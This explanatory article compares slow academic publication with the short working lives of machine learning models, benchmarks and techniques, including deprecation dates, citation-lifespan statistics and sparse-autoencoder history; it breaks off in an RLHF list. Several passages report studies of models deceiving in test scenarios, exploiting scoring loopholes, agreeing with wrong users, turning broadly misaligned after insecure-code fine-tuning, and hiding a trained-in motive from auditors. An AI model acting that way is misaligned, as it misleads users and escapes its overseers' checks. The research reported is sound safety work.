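# Academic publication cycles and the short lifetimes of machine learning methods

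## What publication cycles and method lifetimes are

An academic journal can take many months to review and publish a paper, and a grant or a doctorate takes years. In machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data, developers often replace a model within months, and researchers drop many techniques within a year or two. Developers may therefore replace a system before a study of it is published. This matters to academics from other disciplines who plan to work on AI alignment, and to the supervisors, funders and departments that have to judge their plans.

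In *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff (2023) tested whether large language models can understand and induce false beliefs in others. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, behaved deceptively in 99.16% of simple scenarios, while earlier models lacked the ability. Hagendorff posted the study online on 31 July 2023 and revised it the following February, and the journal PNAS published it on 4 June 2024 (Hagendorff, 2024). OpenAI had released GPT-4's successor, GPT-4o, three weeks earlier, so the percentage described a superseded model when the journal published the study. The comparison between generations of models, arguably the larger result, did not depend on GPT-4 staying current, and anyone interested had already been able to read it online for ten months.

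### Alignment research, interpretability and post-training

In the University of Stuttgart's *New Publication* (2024), Hagendorff's institute announced the article and called it significant for AI alignment. Alignment researchers work on making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend, and on checking that they do. Hagendorff's study concerns the checking, because a model that can deceive its operators could evade their monitoring. Other alignment researchers study how faults arise in training, for instance when a model learns to exploit a loophole in how its trainers score it, or to agree with users who are wrong.

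Interpretability is the study of what a trained model's internal computations represent and how they produce its behaviour. Besides recording a chatbot's answers, as a psychologist might, an interpretability researcher examines its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and may alter them to see what changes. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers manipulated a model's tendency to decline requests through a single direction in its activations, a pattern of numbers that they could strengthen or weaken.

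A developer first trains a language model on a very large body of text. The result, called a base model, continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour or reasoning by teaching it to follow instructions, decline harmful requests or work through a problem in steps. Fine-tuning means additional training on a particular set of examples, which people outside the developer can often do.

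### How results come out

A journal article goes through peer review and enters the permanent record as the formal version of the work. This is called archival publication, and most archival venues refuse papers that another archival venue has already published. Machine learning, unlike most disciplines, also treats conference papers this way. Large conferences such as ICML and NeurIPS review complete papers and publish them in proceedings. A workshop is a smaller meeting, often attached to a conference, with lighter review. Many workshops are non-archival, so authors can normally submit the same paper elsewhere afterwards. A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly before, or without, peer review. Alignment researchers also publish on discussion forums such as LessWrong, where readers criticise posts after they appear, and AI companies describe models and experiments on their own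 websites.

Hiring and promotion committees outside machine learning usually count journal articles and, in some disciplines, books. They often discount conference papers because conferences in their own fields may require only an abstract, so a candidate may have to explain how ICML works. Some committees accept a preprint as a sign of work in progress. Forum posts and company web pages rarely count as publications. Practice varies between departments, so a newcomer should ask before choosing where to publish.

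The article by Betley and colleagues shows how much these habits differ from the field's. It appeared in *Nature*, which any committee would recognise. Its 42 references, apart from one code archive, divide as follows.

| Route | Review before release | Archival | Usual standing outside machine learning | References in Betley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article | Yes | Yes | Counts fully | 5 |
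| Conference paper | Yes | Yes | Often counts for less than a journal article | 16 |
| Workshop paper | Lighter | Often not | Counts for little | 1 |
| Preprint | No | No | Work in progress at most | 17 |
| Forum post | No | No | Rarely counts | 0 |
| Company or laboratory web page | By the organisation itself, if at all | No | Rarely counts | 2 |

Nearly half of the works cited were therefore released in ways that an outside committee would largely disregard, though some of the preprints may since have appeared in a journal or at a conference. The group itself published one line of work in three ways, releasing a preprint in February 2025, a conference paper at ICML the same year, and the *Nature* article, which added new experiments, on 14 January 2026.

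### Four things that go out of date

"Out of date" can describe a model, a benchmark, a technique or a finding, and these age at different speeds and for different reasons.

A model stops being the frontier model, the most capable one publicly available, when its developer or a competitor releases a better one. This can happen several times a year. Releases within one product line can also be close together. The community-kept list at endoflife.date gives 29 September 2026 as the release date of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 17 November, seven weeks later, as that of GPT-6.2 Sol. A model can remain usable after a better one is released. OpenAI classes its models as active, deprecated (still running, but with a retirement announced) or shut down (no longer accepting requests through its standard programming interface). The reported end dates for GPT-4o span eleven months. An answer to a customer's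 question on Microsoft's support site (Patel, 2026) gives 13 February 2026 as its last day in ChatGPT and 31 March as its retirement date on Microsoft's Azure service. A user's October 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum gives 14 January 2027 as its shutdown date, but the only evidence for that date is the thread's title.

Withdrawing a model hurts researchers more than superseding it, because nobody can then repeat the experiment. An open-weight model avoids this problem because researchers can download its parameters and run it after the developer withdraws it. For other models, the best protection is to name the snapshot, a fixed, dated version that the developer offers under a general name such as GPT-4o. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, examined 40 recent evaluations of AI models and found that only seven identified the model that precisely. He chose the 40 by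 hand for variety, so the count does not estimate how common the omission is.

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, become less informative with use. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, Iacono lists OpenAI's own scores of 33.2% for GPT-4o and 74.9% for GPT-5. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites 80.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The testers used different prompts and tools, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but there is clearly less room left to distinguish good models. Researchers can also make a benchmark less reliable by exposing its samples to models. *Frontier Lag* cites an audit of 255 ChatGPT studies, which exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to the models within a year. If such samples enter a later model's training data, a high score may reflect memorization.

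A technique is a procedure that researchers apply to models, such as a training algorithm or an analysis tool. It falls out of use when another procedure does the job better or more efficiently, or when researchers discover that they had misinterpreted its output. How long a technique stays in use is partly independent of how long any model does. Researchers can often use a tool built on one open-weight model with the next, and they can change the tools they use to examine a model while it remains in service.

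A finding is a statement about how models behave, why they behave that way, or what people do with them. Iacono distinguishes the age of the tested model from "claim currency", the extent to which a conclusion still has adequate support after models and products have changed. In his example, the statement that GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, scored 68% on a test will stay true, but "large language models achieve 68%" generalizes from the same experiment to a changing population, and a single release can make it false. He expects rankings and statements that AI can or cannot do a task to go out of date quickly, and findings about trust or working habits to last longer. Error patterns and mechanisms fall in between, because a pattern may persist after the score has changed. This is one author's proposal, and nobody has yet tested whether findings go out of date on this schedule.

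### A finding that outlived its model

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as they expected, but it also gave violent or illegal advice in response to harmless questions and asserted that AIs should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, nor did models trained on the same insecure code in conversations where the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

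GPT-4o left ChatGPT 30 days after the *Nature* article appeared. By then the finding no longer depended on GPT-4o. The group had also seen narrow training lead to broad misbehaviour in the later GPT-4.1, at a rate of about 50% rather than 20%, and other researchers had reproduced the effect in models from the open-weight Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, among others. It also arose in a base model, which rules out a particular developer's post-training as the cause.

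That is one prominent finding, and it may not be typical, because results that fail on the next model attract fewer follow-up studies. The replications that Betley and colleagues list also used models available by 2025, so they cannot show whether the effect persists in the frontier models of late 2026.

### The claim that academic timetables are too slow

Many commentators consider a case like this the exception. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* describes an Oxford University study in which AI often gave wrong health advice. The participants had used GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, and ChatGPT had since moved to GPT-5.2. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, told Axios that new AI research can have "a very short shelf life". The physician Vinay Prasad described a comparison of medical chatbots as "already obsolete"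 when *Nature Medicine* published it in June 2026, four months after its last tests.

Applied to alignment, the claim is that academic papers arrive too late to inform any of developers' decisions. Developers decide how to train and release their next model within months, while an academic needs a grant or a doctoral place, then results, then a reviewed paper. By then, the developers have moved on to systems the paper does not describe. If this is right, a department should hesitate to fund such work on an ordinary timetable, however able the applicant. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, gives the claim some support, finding that models pass out of scientific use sooner with each year of release.

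Publishing delay makes up only part of the lag. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that the median paper in their large sample used models that were already behind the frontier when the tests took place, before any editor had seen a manuscript. Faster release does not remove this earlier lag. Three preprints in Iacono's collection, all posted on the same day in July 2026, had tested only models well over a year old. Academic timetables may still be partly responsible, though. Gringras and Salahshoor do not know why researchers chose the models they did, and if a grant application had fixed the protocol years earlier, the resulting lag would also be a product of those timetables.

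The other reply is that good questions outlast the methods used to study them. A question is method-agnostic if its answer keeps its value when the model or technique used to study it is replaced. "How often does GPT-4 deceive?" is not method-agnostic, but "Does narrow training on bad examples spread to unrelated behaviour?" may be. Axios' own example supports this reply, because the Oxford researchers traced most of the wrong health advice to the way users asked their questions, and users did not change when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Prasad infers obsolescence from the dates of the tests, but a four-month-old comparison can still be correct. Gringras and Salahshoor, who are severe about outdated models, also concede that a finding is not necessarily less true because the model studied is far behind the frontier.

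A defender of the claim can answer that a question may still matter after its answer has gone out of date. A safeguard that holds on one model may fail on a more capable one, and developers need to know whether it holds on the model they are about to release. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the research. Academics writing in Times Higher Education (2026) about a study of students' use of AI in 2024 asked their colleagues to choose between documenting behaviour at one point in time and influencing present teaching and policy. An alignment researcher who wants to explain why a kind of failure occurs can tolerate an older model more easily than a researcher who wants to change next year's release.

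Settling the dispute for a particular project requires knowing how old the model will be when somebody needs the answer, and whether a newer model would change that answer. A supervisor can estimate the model's age before the work begins, but checking a newer model takes a second round of experiments. Of the 40 evaluations that Iacono examined, only three had clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor model.

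## Estimating how long a model, benchmark or technique will stay current

How long a model, benchmark or technique stays current depends on which event counts as the end of its useful life. Published figures exist for four such events, and each suits a different decision.

| Measure | Event that ends the period | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Time at the top of the capability ranking | Another model gets a higher score | Whether a paper can claim to test the best current model |
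| Time until a benchmark is saturated | The best models score too near the maximum to tell apart | Whether a benchmark can still register progress at the end of a project |
| Lifespan in scientific use | The number of papers using the model falls below half its peak | Whether colleagues will still be working with the same model |
| Time until withdrawal | The provider stops accepting requests | When the last experiment must be finished |

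### Time at the top of the ranking

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single capability score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for each model with results on at least four of them. GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release on 14 March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. By June 2026 the lead had changed hands 17 times. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks, and no model after GPT-4 held the lead for 100 days.

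Epoch AI counts any increase in the top estimated score as a change of leader. GPT-5 lost the lead to GPT-5 Pro after 61 days. GPT-5 Pro scored 150.5 and GPT-5 scored 150.0, but the uncertainty interval for GPT-5's score runs from 147.3 to 156.3. If only statistically significant changes counted, several leads would be moderately longer. The index also shifts slightly whenever Epoch adds benchmarks and recalculates old scores.

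Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it rises by roughly 1.9 points during the median lead of seven weeks, much less than the width of GPT-5's interval. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* similarly describes recent changes as faster but smaller. Seven weeks is the right figure for how long an abstract can call a model "the most capable model available", but a poor guide to when the model's successors will behave differently.

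### Time until a benchmark is saturated

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues examined 60 language model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, with higher rates among older ones. Epoch AI puts the usual time to saturation at one to three years, which is one reason it combines many benchmarks into an index. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that this cycle once took years but now takes months.

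SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software repairs, fits Epoch's range. The scores quoted earlier, dated by each model's release, rose by about 42 points in the 15 months from GPT-4o (May 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025), but by only six in the next six months, to 80.8%. The scores are not strictly comparable, so the slowdown is only approximate. Still, if a three-year project had begun in mid-2024 and relied on this benchmark to compare new models, the benchmark would have lost most of its ability to distinguish them about halfway through.

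Epoch AI and METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, launched MirrorCode in late June 2026. It requires a model to rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long, and lets it work for weeks. On 8 July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the best model already scored 56%. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* recommends that frontier models score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark, and describes a benchmark as dead if the top model scores 80% at launch. MirrorCode's 56% is well above the recommended range but below 80%. One score is not enough to estimate when the benchmark will saturate, because the remaining tasks may be the hardest.

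The same newsletter introduced EBR-bench, which has a model play a complex board game repeatedly to test whether it learns from experience. Epoch had seen little evidence of such learning by July 2026. Two benchmarks launched within weeks of each other can therefore stay current for quite different lengths of time, and opening scores are a more useful guide than launch dates when choosing between them.

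A benchmark can also age because the world changes. *Time Waits for No Benchmark* compares ten language models with five widely used benchmarks and reports a significant mismatch between the benchmarks, the models and real-world facts. A model that gives today's correct answer may lose marks because the answer key is old. Outdated answers are a bigger problem for tests of factual knowledge than for tests of behavior, such as whether a model obeys an instruction to stop.

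### Lifespan in scientific use

The most detailed evidence on how long researchers keep using a model comes from Trišović. She tracked 62 language models across 108,514 papers that cited them between 2019 and 2025. Each model had to be publicly accessible and have at least three years of observed use, so the newest models in the study are from 2023.

A paper can cite a model without using it, and such citations may continue long after researchers have moved on. Trišović therefore used the language model GPT-4.1-mini to classify the sentences around each citation as background references, use of the model unchanged, or use after further training. A paper counted as adopting the model if at least one sentence described either kind of use. Only about one in five papers (22,504) met this criterion.

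On sentences she had labelled by hand, the classifier had a false positive rate of 6.0% and missed about 42% of the real cases of adoption. She corrected for the false positives, and argues that the misses matter little because she measures each model against its own peak. That argument holds only if the classifier misses roughly the same share of cases however old a model is.

To define her two measures, let u(τ) be the number of papers that use a model τ years after its release.

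**Time to peak:** τ* = arg max u(τ), the age at which u(τ) is largest.

The **lifespan** is ℓ = τ⁺ − τ⁻, where τ⁻ and τ⁺ are the start and end of the unbroken period around the peak in which u(τ) ≥ ½ u(τ*).

For example, if 100 papers used a model in its best year, its lifespan is the period in which at least 50 papers a year use it. So a model popular in a small discipline can have the same lifespan as one popular everywhere.

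Yearly counts are noisy, so Trišović divided them by the model's highest count and fitted a quadratic curve:

c(τ) = β₀ + β₁τ + β₂τ²

When β₂ is negative, the curve rises and then falls, peaking at τ = −β₁/(2β₂). For models released in 2022, she estimated β₁ at 1.05 and β₂ at −0.26, which puts the peak at 1.05/0.52, or 2.0 years. An individual model's lifespan is the time between the two points where the fitted curve crosses half its maximum.

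The next table gives the peak ages from the curves she fitted to each release year. Its last column adds the peak age to the start of the release year.

| Release year | Models in the fit | Yearly counts per model | Peak age in years | Approximate date of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 13 | 7 | 4.0 | Start of 2023 |
| 2020 | 6 | 6 | 3.4 | Spring 2023 |
| 2021 | 6 | 5 | 2.9 | Late 2023 |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 | 2.0 | Start of 2024 |
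| 2023 | 19 | 3 | 1.5 | Mid-2024 |

To estimate the yearly change, she regressed the logarithm of each model's time to peak on its release year. The coefficient was −0.318, so each later release year is associated with a 27% shorter time to peak (e^−0.318 ≈ 0.73). The same method gives a 23% shorter lifespan for each later year.

The fitted curves also allow a rough estimate in years, which is easier to plan with than percentages. If a curve peaks at 1, its width at half height is 2√(0.5/|β₂|). With the published values of β₂, this width is nearly six years for models from 2019, 2.8 years for models from 2022 and about two years for models from 2023.

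### Whether lifespans are really getting shorter

Trišović left out models whose use was still rising at the end of 2025, because they had no observed peak. This could make recent lifetimes look short, since a recent model is counted only if it peaked quickly. However, she classed only three models as still rising, and only one of them dated from 2023.

The short record of the newest models is a bigger problem. A model from 2023 has only three yearly counts, at ages of about 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 years, so a later peak could not appear in the data. The estimated peak of 1.5 years is the middle of that range. Trišović advises caution about the 2023 figure, and it is best read as "probably early".

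As a check, she repeated the calculation using only models with longer records. Time to peak shortened by 27% a year for models observable for at least two years, 24% for at least three and 18% for at least four. She argues that if missing data explained the trend, the figure would have moved towards zero. It did fall by a third, though, and even in the strictest version the older models had more years in which to show a late peak.

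A comparison at equal ages is more convincing because the length of the record cannot explain any difference. On average, models from 2019 were still gaining users through most of their first four years, whereas models from 2022 peaked after two. A more flexible curve gives similar peaks, at 4.3 years for 2019 models and 1.6 for 2022 models. Lifespans shorten by about 23% a year whether the cut-off is half the peak or any other threshold from 30% to 70%. Merging families such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 into single entries changes little, and time to peak shortens slightly more after controlling for model size.

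Whether the shortening will continue is much less certain. All five peaks in the table fall between the start of 2023 and the middle of 2024. If a burst of better models in that period drew researchers away from everything older, younger models would have shorter lifetimes even without a lasting trend. Trišović does not settle on a mechanism, and these explanations are hard to distinguish using her data. Cutting the 2023 figure by 27% a year would give models released in 2026 a peak at about seven months, but no model in the study is recent enough to support that forecast.

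Annual citation data have other blind spots:

- They cannot show a model that became popular and fell out of use within a single year.
- They date use by publication, so the peak in papers comes later than the peak in laboratories.
- They miss researchers who use a familiar model without citing it. Trišović thinks this mostly shortens the measured lives of older models, which would make her estimate of the shortening conservative.
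- They do not record why researchers stopped using a model.

Trišović also ran the pooled analysis by month, which moved the overall peak from 43 months to 38, but monthly counts were too sparse for many of the less-cited models.

In the study's breakdown by type, 53 of 55 models were open and only three were available through a provider's programming interface. The finding that openness hardly affects longevity is therefore based on very few closed models, and is of little use to an alignment researcher planning to test Claude or ChatGPT. Some models also lasted longer than the averages suggest. Nine of the 26 models from before 2022 still had more than half their peak use in 2025, and GPT-2, by then six years old, was at 78%.

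### Time until the provider withdraws the model

New experiments on a closed model can be run only until the provider retires it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* commits the company to at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and lists a tentative earliest retirement date for each active model, normally a year after release. Some models last little longer than that year. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 and retired it exactly one year later.

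Under the policy in its *Deprecations*, OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, three months for specialized variants and sometimes only two weeks for preview models. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten these periods. By the dates on endoflife.date, GPT-5.3 Chat lasted five months and GPT-5.2-Codex seven, while GPT-5 will have lasted 16 when it closes on 11 December 2026. Google Cloud announces a model's retirement date once the next stable version is out, so a researcher starting a project cannot know how long the model will be available.

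Different snapshots of one model may also be shut down at different times. OpenAI shut down the original May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o on 23 October 2026 and has now confirmed that the August and November 2024 snapshots will end on 14 January 2027. Two studies of "GPT-4o" that used different snapshots could therefore become unrepeatable almost three months apart.

A published retirement date is a better guide to how long a model will stay available than a general assurance. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o and o3 from ChatGPT, a spokesperson told VentureBeat that the company had no current plans to deprecate older models in its programming interface. It has since set end dates for both. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring a model deprives researchers of access for ongoing and comparative studies, and it has kept Claude 3 Opus available after its formal retirement. But Anthropic also says that the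 cost of serving old models rises roughly in line with their number, so a grant application should not count on another exception.

A provider can remove a function before it retires the model. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to organizations that had never used it, and existing customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. A department new to the service has therefore been unable to repeat Betley and colleagues' fine-tuning of GPT-4o there since May, eight months before OpenAI retires the model. Anthropic has removed the "temperature" setting, which controls how much a model's answers vary, from the latest version of its interface. Its newer models also reject non-default temperatures in earlier versions of the interface, so a protocol that fixes the temperature at zero cannot run on them unchanged.

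### Why "months" and "one to two years" can both be right

The table shows how widely the measures can differ. It compares the six longest leads in Epoch AI's data with the time from each model's release to the end of access through its developer's API, using dates from Anthropic, OpenAI and endoflife.date.

| Model | Days at the top of the ECI | Full months from release to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
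| GPT-4 | 352 | 43 |
| o1 | 98 | 22 |
| o1-mini | 96 | 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 16 (scheduled) |
| o3-pro | 58 | 18 (scheduled) |

All six models stayed available for more than three and a half times as long as they led, and o3-pro for about nine times as long. GPT-4's 43 months of availability apply to the general name, and its original snapshot closed after 36 months.

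A model loses the lead as soon as any developer releases one with a slightly higher score. Researchers have less reason to switch so quickly, because they would have to adapt prompts, repeat checks and give up direct comparison with earlier results. Papers using the new model then take time to appear. A model may therefore hold the top rank for only months, even though recent models take one to two years to reach their peak in the literature.

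The figures also describe different models. Epoch's 17 later leaders all date from 2024 or after, while Trišović's sample ends with 2023 and consists mostly of open models. GPT-4 is the only ECI leader in both. These two sources therefore can't show whether the period of scientific use has shortened for leaders since 2024 in step with their time at the top of the ECI.

When a project starts in the same month that the closed model it studies is released, it is reasonable to expect a higher-ranked model within about two months and to plan to finish all experiments on the original within 12 months. The 12-month limit doesn't apply to an open-weight model, so the time available depends on how long colleagues remain interested in it.

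### Estimating the life of a technique

Trišović excluded techniques, so her figures do not apply directly to a training algorithm or an analysis tool. A technique can become outdated even if nobody improves on it, because the models it is used with change. She cites Singh and colleagues (2025), who found that "judges", language models fine-tuned to grade other models' answers, generalize poorly to answers from newer models.

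A researcher can make a usable estimate for a particular technique in an afternoon or two:

1. **Date its introduction.** Use the first public version, usually a preprint, and ignore the later journal date.
2. **Find its peak.** For each year, take a sample of the papers that cite the original and count those whose authors ran the technique themselves. Scale the result up to all the citing papers. Treat the current year as incomplete.
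3. **Date its first serious replacement.** A replacement is serious once researchers unconnected with its developers use it for the same job in place of the older technique. A claim of better results in the paper that introduces it is not enough.
4. **State a range.** The lower end is the time from introduction to the first serious replacement. The upper end is the time from introduction until use fell below half its peak. If that has not happened yet, write "at least" and give the technique's present age.

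Suppose a group posted a technique in March 2024. An estimated ten papers used it that year, 40 in 2025 and 30 in 2026, and outside groups began to replace it in September 2025. At the end of 2026, the estimate of how long it stays current would range from 18 months to at least 33 months. A doctoral student who adopted it in January 2027 would be starting after the lower estimate had passed. The supervisor should ask what the thesis would lose if the student had to change technique in the second year.

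One history is little evidence of how much such lifetimes vary, so it is worth doing the same for two or three earlier techniques that served the same purpose. This works equally well for interpretability tools such as sparse autoencoders and post-training methods such as preference training. If the predecessors lasted one year and four years, the plan should give that whole range, because an average of two and a half years would suggest more precision than the evidence supports.

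## How interpretability and post-training techniques have changed since 2022

Sparse autoencoders were the leading interpretability tool of 2024, but by March 2025 one of the largest groups working on them had moved most of its effort elsewhere. Post-training researchers have changed their preferred algorithm at least twice since 2022. These two histories are a good test of the estimating procedure described above because their important papers have clear dates.

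### What a sparse autoencoder does

Most neurons in a model have no single meaning, which makes it hard to interpret the model neuron by neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The suspected cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, or direction in its activations. This works only if few of the concepts are present at once.

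A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo this mixing. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds h by adding together a few directions from a learned dictionary D, in the proportions given by z. Training minimises

L = E[ ‖h − (b + Dz)‖² + λ‖z‖₁ ]

where b is a constant offset. The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second is the sum of the sizes of the entries in z, so it penalises using many directions at once, and λ sets how heavily. Each entry of z is a "feature". A researcher collects the passages in which a feature is active, looks for what they have in common and gives the feature a label, such as "Korean text".

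A dictionary can rebuild activations accurately with features that match no concept the model uses, because nothing in the formula requires the features to be meaningful. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, therefore treats reconstruction and the recovery of real structure as separate outcomes. Much of the later dispute is about the gap between the two.

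### From a one-layer model to Claude

Lee Sharkey and two colleagues posted an interim report on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in December 2022. The first full paper applying them to language models, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, followed in September 2023, and Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October. Anthropic's researchers trained SAEs on eight billion activations from the 512-neuron MLP layer of a one-layer transformer. They focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features and argued that the typical feature was interpretable.

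The September paper mentions an "ambitious dream" called enumerative safety, in which researchers would list all of a model's features and use the list to guarantee that the model will not deceive anyone. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), published on 21 May 2024, applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The software developer Simon Willison reported the same day that the researchers had extracted millions of features, including one for sycophantic praise (Willison, 2024).

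Other groups were already working on SAEs. In April 2024, the two main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them (Nanda, 2024, *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*). That August the team released Gemma Scope, a free collection of trained SAEs for the open-weight Gemma 2 models, so doctoral students could study SAEs without the computing budget to train them.

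Variants multiplied, most of them attempts to repair a particular fault:

- The penalty on z also shrinks the features that ought to be large. Gated SAEs decide whether a feature is present separately from how strong it is, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature.
- TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of features for each input. BatchTopK shares that budget across many inputs, so that a complicated passage can use more of it.
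- A specialised feature may take over part of a general one, so that a feature for "animal" stays silent whenever "dog" is active. Matryoshka SAEs train dictionaries of several sizes, one inside another, to reduce this.
- Transcoders imitate what a component of the model does to its input, where an SAE describes a single activation.

Researchers mostly compared these designs by how well they reconstructed activations with a given number of features. Designs that ranked well on this measure did not always rank well on others. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK, but had mixed results against JumpReLU on how much the reconstructed activations worsened the model's predictions.

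### Google DeepMind's negative results

In February 2025, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with ordinary statistical classifiers on a large set of detection tasks. Averaged across datasets, classifiers built on SAE features did worse than plain logistic regression in every setting tested. According to the paper, earlier successes each rested on a single example, with comparisons of varying rigour.

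The following month, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result and an accompanying decision. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to be useful for ambitious purposes, they should already make something new possible. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests wrapped in a jailbreak, a text designed to get past a model's safeguards. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 others from different datasets with different jailbreaks.

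The alternative to the sparse autoencoder (SAE) was a linear probe, a weighted sum of activation values fitted to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar jailbreaks. A single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features fitted them but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar jailbreaks, and further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap with the probe. Linear probes on the SAE's reconstructed activations also did worse than probes on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had lost some of the relevant information.

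Smith and colleagues thought this experiment was insufficient on its own, and also considered several other groups' negative results on related tasks and how hard it was to find a realistic task on which SAEs performed best. They made basic SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. However, they said that SAEs were not useless and that it is very hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one.

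In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* went further and gave up complete reverse engineering as the main goal. It recommends trying the simplest method first on a task with a measurable result. The team says its 2024 SAE work would have progressed much faster if it had measured success on such tasks instead of by reconstruction error. Any student who spent that year improving reconstruction scores would have had the same problem, however quickly the resulting papers were published.

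### The case for keeping the tool

A linear probe needs labelled examples, so researchers can only use it to look for something they have already thought of. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) defends SAEs on this basis. It was posted three months after the DeepMind report, and DeepMind's researchers largely agree with it. Smith and colleagues had found SAEs helpful for spotting accidental differences between their harmful and harmless examples, such as requests that ended in brackets. Cleaning the data slightly disadvantaged the SAEs in the experiment, because the linear probes could no longer rely on those differences. However, the team thought it could plausibly have found them by simpler means, given more time.

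SAEs did worse than other methods on detection tasks with labelled data, but nobody had run an equally clear comparison on discovery, where success is harder to define. Saying that SAEs failed is therefore too strong.

Later evidence has not settled the matter. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. Features may be easier or harder to recover from real activations. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test of steering, in which researchers altered a model's activations to change the language of its output. A direction computed as a difference between averages scored 84.5, while the SAE version scored 42.3. But the two methods acted on different layers of the model, so the gap cannot be attributed to the SAE alone.

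Google DeepMind kept releasing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) after it stopped prioritizing them. *Gemma Scope 2*, released on 19 December 2025, contains SAEs and transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, trained partly with the Matryoshka technique.

Anthropic did not make a similar break, and its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still described SAEs as a valuable tool for studying safety-relevant behaviour. It also described two practical difficulties. An SAE gives a separate list of features for every token (a word or part of a word), so a short conversation can yield thousands or even millions of feature activations to interpret, and many features concern dull matters such as syntax. Anthropic's researchers tried averaging the model's activations over a turn of conversation before applying the SAE. A language model judge preferred the averaged features as a description of the turn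 77% of the time, but they were worse for picking out that turn from among ten (74% against 95%).

### What Anthropic added in 2026

Anthropic also has a possible successor, which replaces the list of features with ordinary text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced it on 7 May 2026. One copy of the language model turns an activation into a short written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The researchers train both copies to reduce the error in the rebuilt activation.

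Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of a new interpretability tool on a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to have a hidden motive. An automated auditor with the tool found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data responsible. Without the tool, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Anthropic has also used the tool in pre-release safety checks on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

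The success rate is still low, and the descriptions sometimes contain invented details. Errors about the model's internal reasoning are much harder to check than errors about the text, which are easy to catch. The technique also generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes, which takes too much compute for routine monitoring. The favourable comparison comes from the group that invented the technique, so by the rule given earlier the technique does not yet count as a serious replacement.

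Anthropic's methods are also still changing. Its paper *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) uses another new technique, the Jacobian lens, to identify what a model is ready to put into words at a given moment.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The post-training history starts from a practical problem. People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not write down a rule for it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such judgements into training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, set out the version that became standard, in March 2022:

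1. People write examples of good answers, and the developer fine-tunes the model on them.
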